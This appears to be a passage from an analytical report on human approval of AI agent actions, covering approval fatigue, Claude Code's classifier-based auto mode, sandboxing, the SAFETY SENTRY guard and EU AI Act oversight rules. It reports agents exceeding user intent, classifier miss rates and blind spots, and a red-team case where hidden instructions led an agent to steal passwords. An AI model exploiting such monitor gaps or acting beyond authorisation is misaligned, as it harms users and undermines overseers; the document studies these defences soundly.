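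VoS, DIAL and the refresh trigger all use hard cut-offs, and none of these studies tested a rising probability instead. Comparing the effect of changing the rule with the effect of changing the signal would require testing four triggers on the same tasks, all tuned to intervene equally often: a cut-off and a rising probability based on entropy, and the same two based on estimated value.

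## When a person has to answer

In most of the experiments so far, a model supplied the help. A model can reply within seconds at any hour, and its hundredth reply costs no more than its first. A person may be in a meeting when the request arrives, may have forgotten what the agent was doing, or may approve the action without reading it. When a person answers, the benefit of a request also depends on how many requests came before it, and the cost formula for a fixed cut-off doesn't account for that.

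### Delay, lost context and unread approvals

An agent that needs 50 minutes for a task and asks for approval five times will take 100 minutes if the user takes ten minutes to notice each request. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

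People answer more slowly or less well when they have lost the context. A user who returns after an hour has to work out why the agent wants to delete a folder before deciding whether to allow it. The user has less to work out if the request states the action, the reason for it and what could go wrong.

Approval fatigue is harder to fix. People who see many requests pay less attention to each one, until they approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this problem appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, even though most users were developers who could understand the commands.

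### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on how people respond when the agent asks.

| What users of Claude Code do | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve a request to run a single action | 97% of requests |
| Reject a plan the agent proposes | 39% of plans |
| Write a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |
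| Switch prompts off, or click "don't ask again" for shell commands, at least once | 62% of users |
| Start with all permission prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system. Many of the users' rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of an agent's actions if 97% of them were fine. The rejected plans show that people push back when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on. They don't settle whether people review actions carefully, because a user can dislike a safe plan.

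More experienced users also supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every action to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who reach 750 sessions probably differed from other users at the start.

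Users interrupted most often to correct the agent or add missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own to consult the user, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A model sorted these reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

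Watching works only if the user notices that the agent is going off course, which becomes harder as the commands get longer, and harder still when several agents work at once.

### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic measured attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

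Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic classifier, a model that checks actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Asking a person about everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of the commands overall, so they were a poor backup for it.

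The testers probably did worse than developers protecting their own work would, because they had nothing at stake. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to reverse.

Fatigue raises the cut-off at which asking is worthwhile. For a pure approval step, the earlier formula gives a cut-off of c/g, where g is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action. If a harmful action counts as a loss of 1 and a request as a loss of 0.01, the cut-off is a 5.9% risk of harm when reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions, and 20% when they catch 5%. At a risk of 10%, asking a tired reviewer is therefore a waste of time, but letting the action through is hardly acceptable either, so it would be better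 to block the action or limit the damage it can do. Always asking before an irreversible action likewise gives no protection if the person approves the request without reading it.

Each request also makes later requests less useful. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, two of them dangerous. If the software asks the user about all 100 and the user catches 10% of the dangerous ones, it stops 0.2 dangerous commands on average. If it asks only about the ten it rates riskiest, which include 90% of the dangerous ones on average, and the user catches 17% of those, it stops 0.31. In this example, asking less often stops more dangerous commands as long as the ten requests include at least 59% of them.

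### When Claude Code asks and when it blocks

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Instead of asking the user about each action, the software sorts actions into three tiers, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. The software ignores rules broad enough to permit any code.
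2. Changes to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

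The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It could be higher still, because the 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out anything nobody noticed.

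In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't affect the decision.

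When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It can also ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software returns to asking the user about each action. If the agent is running without an interface, the run ends because there is nobody to ask. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to be wrongly blocked 20 times, so a handover usually means that the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks.

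The block and the handover are both hard triggers, and neither depends on how uncertain the agent is. The classifier assesses how dangerous the action is and whether the user authorised it, so it can stop an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

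A sandbox also reduces the number of requests. It is a closed-off environment where the agent can work freely but can't, for example, reach the internet or change files outside its folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight, leaving the reviewer much closer to the start of the attention curve.

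A sandbox also works when the person has been tricked. In an internal exercise that Anthropic describes, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid instructions to steal passwords among ordinary setup steps. The agent carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee believed the task was legitimate, so a request for approval might not have helped, but a block on outgoing connections would have stopped the theft.

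### Execute, ask or refuse

A classifier that can only allow or block has no separate option for actions that are fine for one user and wrong for another. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) adds a third option, asking the user. Its guard, a 4-billion-parameter model, reads the user's task and known preferences, the run so far and the proposed action, then decides whether to execute, ask or refuse. If it asks, it also writes a reason and a question, so the user doesn't have to reconstruct the situation from the log.

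The guard gives each decision a probability: p_E for executing, p_A for asking and p_R for refusing. If p_R is the largest, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q_E = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q_E is at least τ, the cut-off. If q_E is lower, it asks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.20 for refusing. Then q_E is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, so the software asks with a cut-off of 0.68 and executes with a cut-off of 0.50. The operator can move the cut-off without retraining the guard, and refusals stay the same.

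However, the formula can let an action run when refusing is nearly as likely as executing. If the guard's probabilities are 0.40 for executing, 0.21 for asking and 0.39 for refusing, q_E is 0.66, which is above a cut-off of 0.50, so the action runs. Comparing p_E itself with the cut-off would prevent this, since 0.40 is below 0.50.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard on steps from public benchmarks and from workplace software such as ticketing, medical records and password management. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They then measured the share of actions the guard asked about but should have executed (the over-ask rate) and the share it executed but should have asked about (the under-ask rate).

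| Test and guard | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar services, SAFETY SENTRY | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Familiar services, GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Familiar services, Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| New email service, SAFETY SENTRY | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| New email service, GPT-5.5 | 30.9% | 7.7% |
| New email service, Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.5% | 20.5% |

The comparison favours SAFETY SENTRY because the two larger models had no training on these labels. SAFETY SENTRY's under-ask rate also varied with the agent it guarded, from 5.5% to 14.7% across four combinations of agent model and software.

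Even a low over-ask rate can produce many unnecessary questions, because most real actions are harmless. In the test, 34% of steps called for a question. Suppose only 5% of real actions do, and the rest should run without one. Out of 1,000 actions, the guard would stop to ask about 48 harmless ones and at most 48 that needed a question, so about half of its questions would be unnecessary. With the error rates from the email service, more than three quarters would be unnecessary.

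The right decision also depends on the user. The researchers built pairs of cases in which a note about the user's preferences changed the correct answer, for example because a cautious user wanted to confirm every permanent change. With the note, SAFETY SENTRY chose correctly in 87.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 56.5%.

Chen and colleagues list the hand-set cut-off as a limitation, because a good value depends on the operator's judgement and may take trial and error. They also report the cut-off that minimised the sum of the two error rates, for needless questions and missed ones, in three services: 0.78 for password management, 0.50 for structured data and 0.38 for ticketing. Because the sum weights both errors equally, these values reflect how the guard's scores differ between services, not how much harm a mistake would do. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present them as more cautious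 settings for riskier services.

The earlier calculation of relative harm is a better starting point. If a missed question is 20 times as harmful as a needless one, and the scores are calibrated, the software should execute only when q_E is at least 20/21, or about 0.95. A cut-off of 0.38 would be right only if a missed question were less harmful than a needless one. An operator should first check calibration on a sample of real actions, because training a model to pick the right label doesn't guarantee calibrated scores.

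The guard adds 1.57 seconds to each step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. That is a short delay if it prevents a ten-minute wait for a person, but it adds up to more than five minutes over a run of 200 steps. Chen and colleagues measured how well the decisions matched the labels, but didn't test whether people read the resulting requests more carefully.

### Random requests and planted tests

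Evidence on attention casts doubt on one possible argument for a probabilistic trigger, that unpredictable requests keep reviewers alert. Chen and colleagues cite research on how people work with machines (human factors) that links large numbers of confirmation prompts to alarm fatigue and over-reliance on automation. The essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises findings that people who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice its failures. Neither source, nor the experiment with 1,053 testers, compares random requests with predictable ones.

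A clear disadvantage of random requests is that they include more harmless actions. Suppose a cut-off produces 20 requests and the reviewer should refuse five of them, or 25%. Adding 20 random requests about low-risk actions, where one action in 200 is harmful, lowers that share to 13%. The reviewer has twice as many requests to read and less reason to expect a problem. If reviewers' fatigue depends on the number of requests, as the testers' results suggest, the extra ones probably make them less alert.

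Random checks may also seem arbitrary. If the software asks about a harmless command on Monday but runs the same command without asking on Tuesday, the user can't learn which actions need attention. A reason such as "this deletes files outside the project" gives the user something more specific to review than "random check".

Planted tests are a more promising use of randomness. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a fake dangerous request and afterwards reports whether they caught it. The request never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic measured its testers' attention this way, but without the feedback. Unlike random audits of the agent, planted tests check the reviewer. They also increase the share of requests that should be refused, which may give reviewers a reason to keep reading.

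A company could use the results to decide whether its approval step works. With 200 planted tests and a true catch rate of 13.6%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a failing process from a good one. To find out whether the tests improve attention, the company could give them to only some reviewers and compare the two groups on a few fake requests that both see. The tests take time and may annoy people, so they should be rare, and reviewers should know they exist.

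Asking fewer, larger questions may also help. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so an agent could get a plan approved once and then ask again only before departing from it. This works for choices the user can judge in advance, but it can't replace a check on the exact command, because a plan to "clean up old files" doesn't show which files the agent will delete.

### Models that imitate a supervisor

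A model acting as supervisor doesn't get tired, but it may behave differently from the person it replaces. Teo, Jain and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) with INT-BENCH, a benchmark in which one model solves a problem as a "student" and another watches as its "teacher". The teacher sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it can wait or send a single message, which the student can see as it continues.

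The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and four larger models took turns as the teacher. Across 1,500 mathematics problems, code debugging tasks and brain teasers, the teachers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the cases that the student would have solved alone.

The researchers also showed teachers the student's full reasoning, its answer and whether the answer was correct, then let them choose where to intervene. The intervention rate fell to 54%, and the average intervention point moved to 56% of the way through the reasoning. The teachers left the student alone in more than 97% of the cases it would have got right. Since the student failed 57% of the problems, the teachers must have intervened in more than nine out of ten failures. Their high intervention rate in the live condition therefore came largely from not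 knowing whether the student would succeed.

Fifty people then played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers, using the same student's reasoning. Half of them watched the reasoning live, and the other half saw all of it first.

| Teachers on the 30 brain teasers | Intervened, watching live | Average moment, watching live | Intervened, with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 74% of the way through | 79% |
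| Models | 94% | 24% of the way through | 71% |

People didn't intervene less when they knew the outcome. On the six brain teasers that the student solved alone, people intervened in 37% of cases live and 40% with full information, sometimes to confirm a right answer or point out a flawed step. The models' intervention rate fell from 72% to zero. In the live condition, people also gave the full solution less often than the models did, in 5.4% of their messages compared with 14.2%.

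The models' live interventions helped with the problem at hand. Of these, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the opposite, a net gain of 20 percentage points. With full information, there were fewer interventions, but the net gain per intervention was 30 points. The total gain was slightly smaller, at roughly 16 extra correct answers per 100 problems instead of 18. A live supervisor can't have this information, but the comparison shows how many of the messages were unnecessary.

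The help made no reliable difference on new problems that needed the same skill. Teo and colleagues gave the student the whole earlier episode, including the teacher's message, and then a related problem. Compared with solving the new problem without the earlier episode, accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, all within the range of chance.

The students were simulated, so these results don't show how human learners would respond. The student model could "learn" only from text it was given. Teaching also differs from supervision, because a teacher may let a student struggle in order to learn, while a supervisor usually just wants the task done.

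The gap in behaviour still matters when a model imitates a human supervisor. An agent tested with a model that steps in early and often may do well in the test but struggle with a real person who waits longer and says less. The model that judged when ExpSeek's agents needed guidance similarly called for it at more than 90% of its checks. A prompt asking for restraint may not be enough. When Teo and colleagues told the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary, the results stayed much the same.

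A designer can instead record how often people intervene on the same tasks, when they do so and what kind of message they send, then limit the model to a similar pattern. Labels from a model that already knows the outcome are a poor substitute, because knowing it changed the models' behaviour far more than it changed people's. Human annotators disagree on the right moment to intervene, so the target will be a range of behaviour.

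### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also sets requirements for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk systems, a category that includes uses such as screening job applicants. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

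- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Rombach and colleagues conclude that the law therefore requires calibrated autonomy, meaning that an agent should act alone only as far as its demonstrated competence allows. This is a reasonable way to comply, but the listed points don't include an uncertainty score or a cut-off, or specify whether triggers should be hard or probabilistic.

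They do limit how much a designer can leave to a trigger. An override and a stop button let a person step in at any moment, so a system that let people intervene only when the trigger fired would fall short, however good the trigger. The list doesn't forbid choosing at random which decisions a person reviews, but randomly skipping the review of a job applicant's rejection would be as hard to defend as randomly skipping the approval of a large payment.

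The point on automation bias is most relevant to the number of requests. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Approval fatigue is an example of such a cause. A warning might make a reviewer aware of the bias, but the reviewer still has to answer the 50 prompts that come before the dangerous one.

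Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date of that regulation's entry into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

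Technical standards may eventually give more detail on how to build the oversight. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
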